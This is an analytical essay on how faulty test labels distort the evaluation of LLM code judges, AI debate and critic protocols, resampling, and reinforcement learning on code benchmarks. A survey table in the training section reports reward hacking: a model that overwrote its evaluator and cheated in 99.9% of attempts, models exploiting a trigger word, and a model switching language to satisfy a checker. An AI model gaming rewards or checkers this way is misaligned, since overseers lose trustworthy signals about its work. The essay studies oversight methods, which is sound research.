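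Of all programs, a share *pb* are correct but fail the tests, and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) are wrong and fail. The measured rate of wrong endorsements is the share of these failing programs that the judge endorses:

[*pbt* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*f*] / [*pb* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)].

Suppose models write 2,000 programs and 85% of them are correct. With *b* at 15% and *a* at 5%, the tests reject 255 of the 1,700 correct programs and 285 of the 300 wrong ones. A judge who approves 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones will approve about 242 of those 255 and 57 of those 285. The benchmark counts all 299 approvals as errors, out of 540 failing programs, so the judge appears to approve 55% of wrong programs when the true rate is 20%.

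A perfect judge would approve all 255 correct programs and no wrong ones, and would measure 47%. A judge that approved 70% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones would measure 44%, and so would look better than the perfect judge.

Only 15 of the 1,460 programs that pass are wrong, so the judge's measured rate of endorsing correct code is 94% instead of 95%. Nearly all the distortion is in the rate of wrong endorsements, which matters most to researchers who want a judge to catch bad code.

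Better programmers make it worse:

| Share of programs truly correct | Measured rate, judge with a true rate of 20% | Measured rate, perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 14% |
| 85% | 55% | 47% |
| 95% | 76% | 75% |

As models improve, they write fewer wrong programs, but faulty tests still reject correct ones, so false fails make up a growing share of failures. As that share, *p*, approaches 1, the judge's measured rate of approving bad code approaches *t*, the rate at which it approves good code.

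The 15% is only an illustration. Elasky and Nakasako also found broken tests in 15% of BigCodeBench's tasks, but a broken test may reject all correct programs for its task or only a few, so the share of correct programs rejected may not be 15%.

### Two debaters and one broken test

The formula applies to one program at a time, but a two-proposer round has two programs for the same task. With the same error rates, if false fails occurred at random among programs, both programs would be correct in about 22% of the rounds where both fail the tests.

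Wrong verdicts cluster on the tasks whose tests are faulty. Suppose the tests for 15% of tasks reject every program, and the remaining tests never reject a correct one. A correct program still has a 15% chance of failing, but now both programs are correct in about 65% of the rounds where both fail. (This assumes that the two models make mistakes independently. If they always made them on the same tasks, the share would be 48%, compared with 12% if wrong verdicts were spread at random.) One broken test can cause both failures, so the second failure is much weaker evidence of bad code than it seems.

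The judge's verdicts may not be independent either. When two models write programs that agree, a judge may reasonably take the agreement as a sign that both are right. This may have happened with the random dates in task 120, where one off-by-one mistake in the test was counted as two errors by the judge. In such cases the judge endorses rejected programs more often than *t* implies, which raises the measured rate further above the true one.

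### What could have produced the 90%

In February, Elasky and Nakasako blamed credulous judges for the increase in wrong endorsements from 30% without speeches to 90% in debate. Elasky and colleagues wrote in May that noise in the specifications and tests caused the increase, and that this was also the explanation in the earlier work.

The formula helps to separate the two explanations. Let *w* be the share of failing programs that are in fact correct. The measured rate is then

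*wt* + (1 − *w*)*f*.

*w* depends on the programs and the tests, not on the format of the discussion. If the formats used the same programs, or equally good ones, a large *w* could make both rates too high but couldn't separate them by 60 points, so debate must have changed *t*, *f* or both. That means the judge approved programs it would have rejected without a debate.

Faulty labels explain little of the gap between the judge's 30% endorsement rate for failing programs without debates and its 90% rate with them, unless the judge was unusually likely to reject exactly the programs that the tests wrongly rejected. For faulty labels to explain the whole gap, at least 60% of the failing programs must have been correct, and the judge must have rejected most of those until it read a debate. If it had endorsed 90% of the correct programs without debates, then at most a third of the failing programs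 could have been correct, since otherwise the baseline would have been above 30%. Even if debate then led the judge to endorse every correct program, it must also have endorsed at least 85% of the incorrect ones to reach 90%.

A critic's incentive to point out mistaken tests doesn't explain the gap either, because the measured rate falls when a judge believes the critic and rejects the program. If the program was correct, the benchmark records the judge's mistake as an improvement. A proposer who truthfully defends good code against a bad test could raise the rate, and so could two proposers with no reason to attack each other, whether their code was good or bad. The 90% came from debates between two proposers, with no separate critic.

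The two accounts also conflict about whether the experiments used the original benchmark or the cleaned BigCodeBench+. If the experiments used the original, all of its faults were still present and *w* could have been large. If they used the cleaned version, the case for blaming the tests is weaker.

The pass rate suggests that the rounds used the cleaned version of the benchmark. Both GPT-5-mini programs passed in 82% of rounds, while 15% of the original tasks had broken tests. If all of those tests rejected valid programs, both programs could pass in at most 85% of rounds on the original benchmark. That would leave only about 3% of rounds for failures caused by real mistakes or misread descriptions, which seems low for a small model. This is only weak evidence, because some broken tests may let valid programs through.

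Researchers could settle this without running new debates. They could keep the February programs and the judge's verdicts, run the programs on repaired tests, and recompute the rate for each format. Where the original description was ambiguous, a person would have to decide whether the program fits a reasonable reading of what the model saw. If debate's rate stayed near 90%, the debates misled the judge, but if it fell to roughly the rate without speeches, the labels were wrong. By June, Elasky and colleagues had dropped BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math from their debate experiments because too many labels were wrong.

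### Correcting a score for known errors

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 that works equally well for programs. If *s* is the share of programs that pass, then

*s* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*s* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

In the example with 2,000 programs, 73% pass. Subtracting 0.05 from 0.73 and dividing by 0.80 gives the true share, 85%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to scores from model judges. In one of its examples, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so a model that never gave a right answer would score 30%.

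The denominator, 1 − *a* − *b*, is Youden's *J*. It equals the share of correct programs that the tests accept minus the share of wrong ones that they accept, so it is 1 for perfect tests and 0 for a coin toss. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the correction requires a nonzero *J* and a separate set of examples with known answers for estimating the error rates. For a code benchmark, experts must decide whether each program in a sample is really correct.

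A small *J* makes the correction unreliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that errors in the estimated rates grow in proportion to 1/*J*, and cites earlier work in which the variance of the corrected score grows with 1/*J*². It also warns against using one set of error rates to compare several models.

That warning matters for code. Suppose researchers estimate *b* at 15% from one model's programs, then score a second model that is equally good but tends to interpret vague descriptions the way the tests' author did. The tests wrongly reject only 5% of its correct programs, so it passes 81.5% of the time. The correction raises this to 96%, although only 85% of its programs are correct, the same share as for the first model. The correction also widens the gap between the two models from 8.5 points to almost 11. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026)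 reaches the same conclusion about judges, whose error rates can depend on what they read. It recommends correcting a score only where the calibration examples cover the agent being scored, and otherwise reporting a set of possible values.

Often nobody knows the right answers for any sample. Hui and Walter's 1980 method can still estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by applying both to two populations. For code, the two tests could be the test suite and a judge, and the populations could be programs from a strong model and programs from a weak one. Each population gives three independent numbers: the shares of programs that both accept, that only the suite accepts, and that only the judge accepts. Together, the populations give six numbers for six unknowns, which are the four error rates and the share of correct programs in each population.

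The method works only if the two populations contain different shares of correct programs, each test has the same error rates in both populations, and the tests' errors are independent given whether a program is correct. Programs from a strong and a weak model easily meet the first condition. They may well break the second, since a weak model's mistakes can be easier to catch. An ambiguous description can break the third, because a judge who adopts the interpretation behind the reference solution will make the same mistakes as the tests, and the method will count their agreement as evidence that both are right.

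Adding more judges doesn't remove the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine model judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, less than one such item would be expected. The nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

Asking the same judge many times does not reliably correct its errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates a model's error rates from its repeated ratings. This requires the model to accept correct items more often than wrong ones, which means its two error rates must add up to less than 1. The smallest model evaluated barely qualifies, with a sum of 0.908, and it accepts 78.6% of the wrong items. A majority vote among its ratings would approve most of the wrong items, no matter how many ratings were collected.

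### Resampling until something passes

Developers also use tests to choose among programs. The simplest way is to have a model write one program after another and keep the first that passes. The share of wrong programs among those that pass is

(1 − *p*)*a* / [(1 − *p*)*a* + *p*(1 − *b*)].

With the same tests as before, about 6% of the programs that pass are wrong if half of the model's programs are correct. If only 5% are correct, the share is 53%, because there are many more wrong programs that could pass.

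Further attempts at a task make the model more likely to return a program, but they don't lower this share. If each attempt is independent, the first program to pass is equally likely to be wrong whether it comes on the first attempt or the fiftieth.

Over a whole benchmark, allowing more attempts per task raises the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the model writes correct programs 50% of the time on half of the tasks and 5% of the time on the rest. With one attempt per task, 13% of the passing programs are wrong, since most passes come from the easier tasks. With unlimited attempts, every task eventually gets a passing program, and 29% of these programs are wrong.

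*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed this with models of that period, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The researchers generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task with each model, used the original tests to accept or reject them, and then checked the accepted programs on the longer HumanEval+ suite. Models with lower single-attempt accuracy had more false passes, and the relationship was close to linear. Some models had so many false passes that even unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

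They also weighed the penalty for a false pass against the value of a correct program. When the penalty was four times the value, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. The models are old now, but the arithmetic applies to any model that makes many attempts at tasks it usually fails.

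Stroebl and colleagues treated programs that passed the full suite as correct and assumed that the tests had no false fails. The first assumption could only make them undercount false passes. The second is riskier because it may have led them to count reasonable answers as false passes. They mention a HumanEval task where some programs raise an error on an empty list while the tests expect an empty list back, and concede that such edge cases are often ambiguous.

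They also considered false fails generally less of a problem, since one can keep sampling until a correct program passes. They noted that a verifier might reject every correct solution, but it was unclear whether this happens in practice. It happened in BigCodeBench's task 939, whose original test required three files in one folder to have the same name. When *b* is 100%, the formula implies that every program that passes is wrong. A developer who kept resampling on that task until a program passed could end up with one that overwrites two of the user's three files.

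### Training on the verdicts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a test verdict directly changes the model. GRPO, a common method, has the model write a group of programs for one task and gives each a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward, scales the result, and trains the model to make programs with above-average rewards more likely.

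A correct program earns a reward with probability 1 − *b* and a wrong one with probability *a*. The difference is *J* again, so *J* determines how strongly training favours correct code as well as limiting the correction of a score. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the case where tests err at random. When *J* is above zero, the model learns, and noise mainly slows it down. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero wrong programs come to dominate its output.

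Elasky and colleagues consider false passes more harmful in training than false fails, which only withhold a reward. The experiments in *Rate or Fate?* partly support this view. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report the code results from those experiments in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors. The model scored 20.8 without noise. With *J* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes. The score fell further with mostly false passes, but most of that drop also occurred with mostly false fails.

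What matters more, Gupta and Joshi conclude, is whether the model can learn to trigger the error. Their survey includes outcomes as different as these:

| Error in the reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Flipped rewards on 40% of mathematics questions | Accuracy reached 72.0%, against 75.9% without flips |
| A false reward for arithmetic answers with the trigger "python" | Accuracy was 0.6%, against 85.6% without errors |
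| An evaluator that the model could overwrite while learning to code | The model cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of tasks |

A model can easily learn to exploit a fixed trigger because, unlike random flips, it follows a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the source of the "python" result, notes that neither the overall error rate nor *J* predicts which of the outcomes in its title will occur. Random flips can also cause collapse. In the study with 40% flips, a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with only 30% flipped.

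Weak test suites are an in-between case. They accept the same wrong program every time, so their errors are not random, but a model may have no simple way to trigger them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied how such suites affect training, using MBPP, the set of basic Python problems. He trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks, once with the original tests as the reward (about three per task) and once with extra tests from the EvalPlus project (about 105 per task). He ran each version five times for 400 steps and used the extra tests to evaluate both on other tasks.

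The weak tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training but had almost no effect on the model's ability. On the other tasks, the model trained with them did only 0.20 points worse, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points at the 95% level.

GRPO's arithmetic helps explain this. When a correct program and a false pass are in the same group, both earn 1, so the reward doesn't push the model from one towards the other. Training favours wrong code over correct code only in groups where every passing program is a false pass, which were 11.9% of the groups with any passing program. Even there, the model had no single trick to repeat. For the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and the share of false passes didn't grow during training. Larger models, or models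 trained for longer, might still find something to exploit, and Zhang limits the claims to small models and short runs.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Only 47.6% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The rest included correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected and programs that failed on inputs outside the task. The longer suite's verdict was therefore wrong or debatable in roughly half of these cases. Stroebl and colleagues used that suite as their standard of truth, so their rates of false passes may be too high, though the share of wrong or debatable verdicts could be quite different on HumanEval.

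False fails can also distort training and scores. If a broken test rejects every program, all rewards in the group are 0, no program is above average, and the model learns nothing from the task. If the test accepts only one reading of an ambiguous description, the model can learn to guess that reading, which raises its score without improving its programming. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected English answers, so the model answered in Chinese.

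Task 939 would do more harm than either. Its *b* is 100%, so its *J* is −*a*, which is below zero, and training would favour a program that overwrites files. A benchmark can have a good average *J* and still contain tasks like this, because a few negative values barely change an average over a thousand tasks.

Researchers can adjust the rewards for known error rates, much as Rogan and Gladen corrected prevalence estimates. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from one such method with real checkers. But the adjustment assumes one error rate for all correct programs and another for all wrong ones, and it failed in a study where the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes.

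Finding the faulty tasks before training may be more useful. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This check takes little compute and predicted fairly well where false passes would later earn rewards (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect). On the tasks it flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the problem. The repairs need checking too. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the benchmark's reference patch.

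## May and June 2026: what critics and judges add on better-tested problems

By May 2026, Elasky and colleagues had moved their debate experiments from BigCodeBench to tasks whose labels they trusted more, and debate looked much better. Adding a critic helped a weaker judge tell right answers from wrong ones in three of five pairs of models, and made no measurable difference in the other two.

### How CodeContests+ got its tests

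The coding tasks came from CodeContests+, a rebuilt version of AlphaCode's contest dataset. AlphaCode's developers had counted false passes in the original dataset, and *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that it also had many false fails. About a third of the altered inputs that AlphaCode's developers had added as tests broke the rules of their own problem. For example, an altered input might contain a loop when the problem allows only graphs without loops, so no output is correct.

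Wang and colleagues had language models write three kinds of program for the problems:

- A generator produces inputs, including awkward cases and inputs large enough to expose slow programs.
- A validator checks each input against the limits stated in the problem. If an input fails, the model that wrote the generator gets the reason and tries again.
- A checker decides whether an output is valid when a problem has several right answers, so that the tests don't insist on one of them.

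A known correct solution supplies the expected outputs. To evaluate the new tests, Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million programs that people had submitted to contests, already labelled correct or incorrect, on both the old tests and the new ones. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. This is surprising, because AlphaCode's developers had kept a new input only if 30 correct submissions agreed on its output. The new tests reliably separated correct from incorrect submissions on almost twice as many problems as the old ones. Some errors remain, because a validator can miss a limit stated in the problem, and no automatic check catches the omission.

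### The experiment

Elasky and colleagues drew 1,000 of these problems and removed those with timeouts, leaving 976. The removal matters because they told the judge to ignore speed, while the tests include inputs meant to catch slow programs. They also added the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the grid puzzles used in February.

The proposer writes an answer, and the critic reads it and says whether it agrees. Both then give two rounds of speeches, as in February, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. Because the critic can agree with the proposer, both debaters can win or lose together. Consultancy uses the same format without the critic. In two shorter formats without speeches, the judge sees either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's opening statement.

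The main measure is macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting correct answers and one for spotting incorrect ones. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Tasks | Critic's lead over the judge alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge's checking rate, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19 | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
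| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 18 | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 12 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | −6 | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 1 | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The leads and gains are in points of macro-F1. Each lead is approximate and is the critics' score, calculated from the published counts of their verdicts, minus the judge's score on bare answers. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the code. The last two gains could be due to chance, and the experiment could not have detected gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

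Debate improved the judge's decisions mainly on wrong programs. In the first pair, the counts imply that the judge approved about 61% of wrong programs in consultancy and 33% in debate, and rejected about 5% of correct programs in both. February's debates between two proposers had seemed to have the opposite effect.

Adding a critic also takes more computing, so the researchers tested a second consultant in the critic's place. The second consultant gave the judge another defence of the answer but no reason to doubt it. With the larger Qwen models, two consultants did no better than one, and with the smaller ones the judge's score fell by 5.6 points.

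### A better judge needs the critic less

The 14-point gain on code depended partly on instructions for the judge to trace an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, reject a program only with a concrete failing input, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The researchers deleted these instructions and had the judge rule again on the same transcripts. They also tried a stronger judge, the model that had played the proposer and critic.

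| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (could be chance) |

The debate scores hardly change from row to row, and the gain shrinks because the judge's scores without a critic rise. About half of the original 14 points came from instructions that lowered the smaller judge's scores in consultancy, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the sounder estimate for this pair. They did not rerun the puzzles with simpler instructions, so those gains may be inflated in the same way. However, simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because it produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read.

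### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does from the answer alone, and the judge must treat the critic's opinion as a claim to check. All five proposers were better at checking answers than at finding them, but the judges for two of them gained nothing, so that advantage isn't enough on its own.

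The first condition has good support. Of the five critics, only the three with a clear lead produced gains, and most of the gain disappeared when the researchers narrowed the lead by upgrading the judge.

The second is harder to establish. The gpt-oss judge checked the code in 82% of its correct consultancy verdicts, 31% of its correct debate verdicts and 16% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the critic's opening. Yet its macro-F1 barely changed. It seems to have replaced its own checking with the opinion of a critic that was no better than it was. If that critic had been much better, a judge that copied it without checking would have improved too. No pair in the experiment had a superior critic and a judge that didn't check, so the results can't show whether checking is necessary.

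The checking rates are also rough. Claude Opus produced them by reading transcripts and answering a questionnaire about each one. On code it read about 20 transcripts for each type of verdict, and no person had verified its labels.

The later speeches added nothing measurable. In the three pairs that gained, verdicts with and without these speeches agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. On code, leaving them out cut the estimated cost of debating and judging all 976 answers from $58 to $21. The researchers therefore recommend one answer, one critique and one verdict, but leave open whether the later speeches would help in training.

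### Four disputes over code

Elasky and colleagues print excerpts to show how critics and judges succeed and fail. They also print the full transcripts for two of the coding examples, and both transcripts differ from the paper's summaries of them.

*Construct a tree* gives a program two numbers, *n* and *s*. The program must build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or print "No" if no such tree exists. (A node's subtree is the node and everything below it.) The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached when every other node is attached directly to the root. The proposer's program used *n* as the minimum instead, so it failed to print "No" for totals from *n* to 2*n* − 2. When the judge saw only the program, it worked through the problem's examples, added one trivial case and approved it. In the debate, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that the program prints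 a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 5, and rejected it.

According to the summary, the critic supplied the argument that led the judge to this test. In the transcript, the critic officially agreed with the program, but the software failed to hide the critic's private reasoning, which appeared in its first speech. There the critic worked out the 2*n* − 1 limit and found that the program would mishandle the input `2 2`. It then cited an instruction not to change its position and defended the program. The judge probably got the idea from this passage, but it built the failing input itself and ruled against both debaters.

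Nobody noticed a second bug. The program numbers each new node one too high when it records possible parents, so for the input `3 6`, where the answer is a simple chain, it makes node 3 its own parent.

In the next example, *Blocked Points*, the task is to find the smallest number of grid points to block so that no path leads from inside a circle of radius *n* to the outside. The program printed four times the smallest power of two that is at least *n*. This matches all three sample answers in the problem, but for *n* = 4 it gives 16 instead of the correct 20.

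According to the summary, the critic correctly objects that the program fails for *n* = 0, and the judge ignores the objection and invents a line of code that handles that case. In the full transcript, the line exists and the program prints the right answer for 0. The critic was attacking a different program, which prints 4*n*, and had accepted the proposer's faulty formula. The judge was right to dismiss the objection, but it then mistakenly compared the program's output with "expected" answers from the same formula. For *n* = 10 it expected 64, but the right answer is 56.

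So the critic reached the right verdict without a valid argument, and the judge took the argument's failure as a reason to approve the program. The judge was wrong, but it did not ignore a sound counterexample. The mismatch also casts some doubt on the checking rates, because the summaries draw on the same model-written reviews.

*The Tournament* shows a critic inventing a fault in a proposer's program that passed all ten tests. The critic traced the program by hand through the problem's first example but left out a step that reduces a counter at the end of each pass through a loop. Its trace ended in −1, but the program prints 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the trace.

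In *Two Teams*, the judge invented the fault. Both debaters agreed that the program was correct, and it passed all ten tests. The judge objected that the program writes to position −1 of a list, which in Python means the last position, and so corrupts the data. The line just above prevents this:

`if prev_node != -1:`

To support the claim, the judge produced two contradictory traces of one example, and neither matched the real output. The researchers suspect that their instruction to find a concrete failing input encouraged this. Cases like this led them to try the simpler instructions.

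Critics missed faults more often than they invented them. Depending on the model, they objected to a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of all coding cases and endorsed a wrong one in 7.2% to 17.3%. The second range understates how often they missed faults, because most of the programs were correct. The best critic endorsed 27% of the wrong programs and the worst endorsed 53%. False objections were rare on the puzzles, at 0.8% to 1.7%. The researchers think this is because a made-up rule has to fit several worked examples, while a made-up trace of code looks plausible to anyone who doesn't run it.

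### The June discussion

In June, Elasky and colleagues rewrote their online post about the work and added three sets of competition mathematics problems. They had left mathematics out of the May paper because mathematics benchmarks grade only the final answer. In their pilot debates, a critic had accepted a solution with the right final answer even though nobody had verified its main step. For the new results, they corrected the labels in one of the three sets.

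| Proposer and critic / judge, mathematics | Bare answer | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two rows as successes for debate, among five successes in eight pairings across code, puzzles and mathematics. That count is right if consultancy is the baseline, but in all three rows consultancy did worse than showing the judge the bare answer, because the proposer's defence persuaded the judge to agree. Compared with the bare answer, full debate helped only the first pair. For gpt-oss, the critic mostly undid the harm the defence had caused. The coding result for the larger Qwen models is stronger, since the judge scored 0.661 on bare answers and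 0.833 with debate.

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments worried that a judge can raise its macro-F1 by being balanced as well as by being right. If half of all answers are correct, a judge that guesses at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 when it approves half of them, but about 0.40 when it approves 90%. Debate could then look better just because it makes judges approve less often. Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen models on code. Random judges with the same approval rates as the real ones, 79% in debate and 86% in consultancy, would differ by about one point, while the real judges differed by 14. The gain also appears in Youden's *J*, which is zero for any random judge, and in plain accuracy, where it is 7.6 points on code and about 11 on the puzzles. So the improvement is real, but it looks larger in macro-F1 than in accuracy.

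The same commenter objected that a critic who may agree with the proposer isn't an adversary, and called the format "a scaffolded grader". The researchers agreed that their format is non-adversarial. They had chosen it for a fair comparison with consultancy, in which nobody has to defend an answer they think is wrong, and they plan to test competitive versions in training. Irving and colleagues originally claimed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but nobody in these debates had a reason to lie. The experiment shows that an independent second opinion can help a judge, which is useful but a much weaker claim.

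Another commenter pointed out that the critic and judge in every pair came from the same model family, so they might overlook the same errors. The researchers thought this likely and said they would test mixed pairs.

Elasky and colleagues wrote that their own judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, even though it had been told to check everything. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong.

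A judge who copied every verdict would score zero when the critic was wrong, so the judge exercised some independent judgement. Copying also doesn't explain part of the drop, because critics make mistakes on harder problems, where the judge would do worse anyway. But the judge's verdict after the debate was right on 87.9% of the coding problems, compared with 89.4% for the critic's own verdict, so anyone who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. A separate judge is useful when the critic may be unreliable or dishonest, provided it corrects more of the critic's errors than it adds of its own.

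### Judging code from the specification alone

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well five models judge code without debate, given only the specification and the program. The models rejected many correct programs, especially when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Among the three closed-source models, GPT-4o showed this pattern most strongly, though in several settings it accepted almost no buggy code.

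In November 2026, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* repeated the study with six newer models. Under the longer prompt and the original scoring, they rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, while the older models had averaged 60.7%. With labels checked against the written requirements, the figure fell to 5.9%, or 3.7% when the prompt asked only for a verdict. Much of the models' apparent strictness therefore came from errors in the labels. Repeated requirements added to the problem. The 533 entries from MBPP contain only 91 different requirements, so one bad label could count against a model several times.

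The researcher looked for counterexamples to programs that the models had rejected, even though the programs were labeled correct and passed the strongest public tests. This search exposed defects in 79 programs that had already survived the audit of the labels.

When most code is correct, even a low rate of false rejection can make many of a reviewer's complaints wrong. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, a reviewer with the 5.9% rate rejects nearly all the buggy ones and about five of the 90 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections are mistaken. The programs reviewed were also short and had fairly clear requirements. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) traced 27% of the judging failures it analysed to ambiguous requirements, which a better model can't always resolve. Its judges also underrated code written by people, possibly because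 it looks less natural to a model than another model's code.

A judge who reads code can slip into describing what the code does instead of what it should do. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, tried to prevent this by hiding the code. Their system, TRAILS, works in four steps:

1. A model reads the specification and lists different situations that the program should handle.
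2. It writes inputs for each situation, and the system runs the program on them.
3. A model sees the specification, an input and the program's output, and decides whether the output is right.
4. The system accepts the program if the model approves enough of the outputs. A threshold of 80% generally worked best.

In one example, Alice and Bob take turns in a coin game, and the specification has Alice go first. A judge who read the faulty program followed its logic and agreed that Bob would win. When the judge was shown only the input and the output "Bob", the judge noticed the contradiction.

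On harder contest problems, TRAILS raised the correlation between verdicts and true labels from 0.33 to 0.43 for one model and from 0.19 to 0.25 for another, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Despite these gains, both models remained poor judges. The system also used 10 to 20 times as many tokens as a single reading. Tambon and Papadakis chose the threshold using results on the same problems.

Hiding the code also makes some bugs harder to catch. The system discards any input that crashes the program, because either the input or the program could be at fault. One program recursed endlessly whenever its first number was larger than its second, so the system discarded every input that would have exposed the bug and kept only correct outputs. A judge reading the code is more likely to spot an error like that. On the contest problems with one of the models, TRAILS consistently recognised 48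 correct programs that neither of the two reading methods did. But plain reading consistently caught 27 incorrect programs that the other methods missed, compared with 14 for TRAILS.

### What each can settle

Tests, judges and critics tend to fail in different places, so one can often correct another.

| | What it does well | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests** | Run the program and report exactly what it does | Cover only the inputs someone anticipated, and enforce that person's reading of the task |
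| **Judge** | Compares a program's behaviour with the meaning of the text | Misreads what the program does, or yields to a persuasive defence |
| **Critic** | Suggests inputs and faults that nobody had considered | Misses many bugs and invents others |

The four disputes suggest that critics are most useful when they supply an input that someone can run. If the claimed failure doesn't happen on that input, the objection fails, however well the critic argued it. None of the debaters or judges could run code, and running it would have settled three of the disputes immediately. The code for *Blocked Points* prints 1 for *n* = 0, the code for *The Tournament* prints 3 for its first example, and the code for *Two Teams* prints the expected output.

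Even if the program behaves as the critic described, the judge still has to decide whether that behaviour is wrong. Running the *Blocked Points* program with *n* = 4 gives 16, but a judge who believes the proposer's formula can't tell from that number whether the program is wrong. The judge has to work out the right answer from the problem, without relying on the program or its author. This is feasible for a small case, because a person can draw a circle of radius 4 and count the points.

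When a task's text is ambiguous, as in the second-largest task, a critic, a careful judge and running the code can together establish only that the text allows two answers. A benchmark that records only "pass" or "fail" cannot represent this, so someone has to rewrite the task, remove it or accept both answers.

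## 2024 to 2026: audits find tests that reject correct work

BigCodeBench tasks require single functions, while tasks in SWE-bench and its successors require changes to real code bases. AI companies quote scores on the latter when they launch coding models. Several teams have audited these benchmarks without using debate and found many tests that reject correct work.

### How an issue becomes a task

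Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023. They built it from the histories of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, where a user reports a bug or requests a feature in an "issue". A developer answers with a "pull request", a set of changes to the code that usually includes new or edited tests. Each task pairs a resolved issue with the pull request that resolved it:

- The text of the issue is the specification.
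- The code as it stood before the change is the starting point.
- The developer's change is the gold patch.
- The tests are the oracle. Some fail on the old code and must pass after the fix. Others, the regression tests, pass on the old code and must still pass.

The model sees the issue and the old code but not the tests. It solves the task only if its patch passes both groups.

This method produces realistic tasks with little work because people have already written every part, but they wrote the parts for another purpose. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that issues and pull requests often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, and that the tests in a pull request validate one specific change. The developer who writes those tests can see the finished code, so it is natural for them to call a new helper function by its name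 or compare an error message word for word. Such tests do no harm in the project, where the code has that function and that message, but a benchmark runs them on code written by a model that has seen neither.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The task is to resolve an issue in which a date-picking widget crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that appears nowhere in the issue. For other invalid dates, the widget returns what the user entered. A patch that does the same for an enormous year fixes the crash but fails the test.

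### OpenAI filters the benchmark, then drops it

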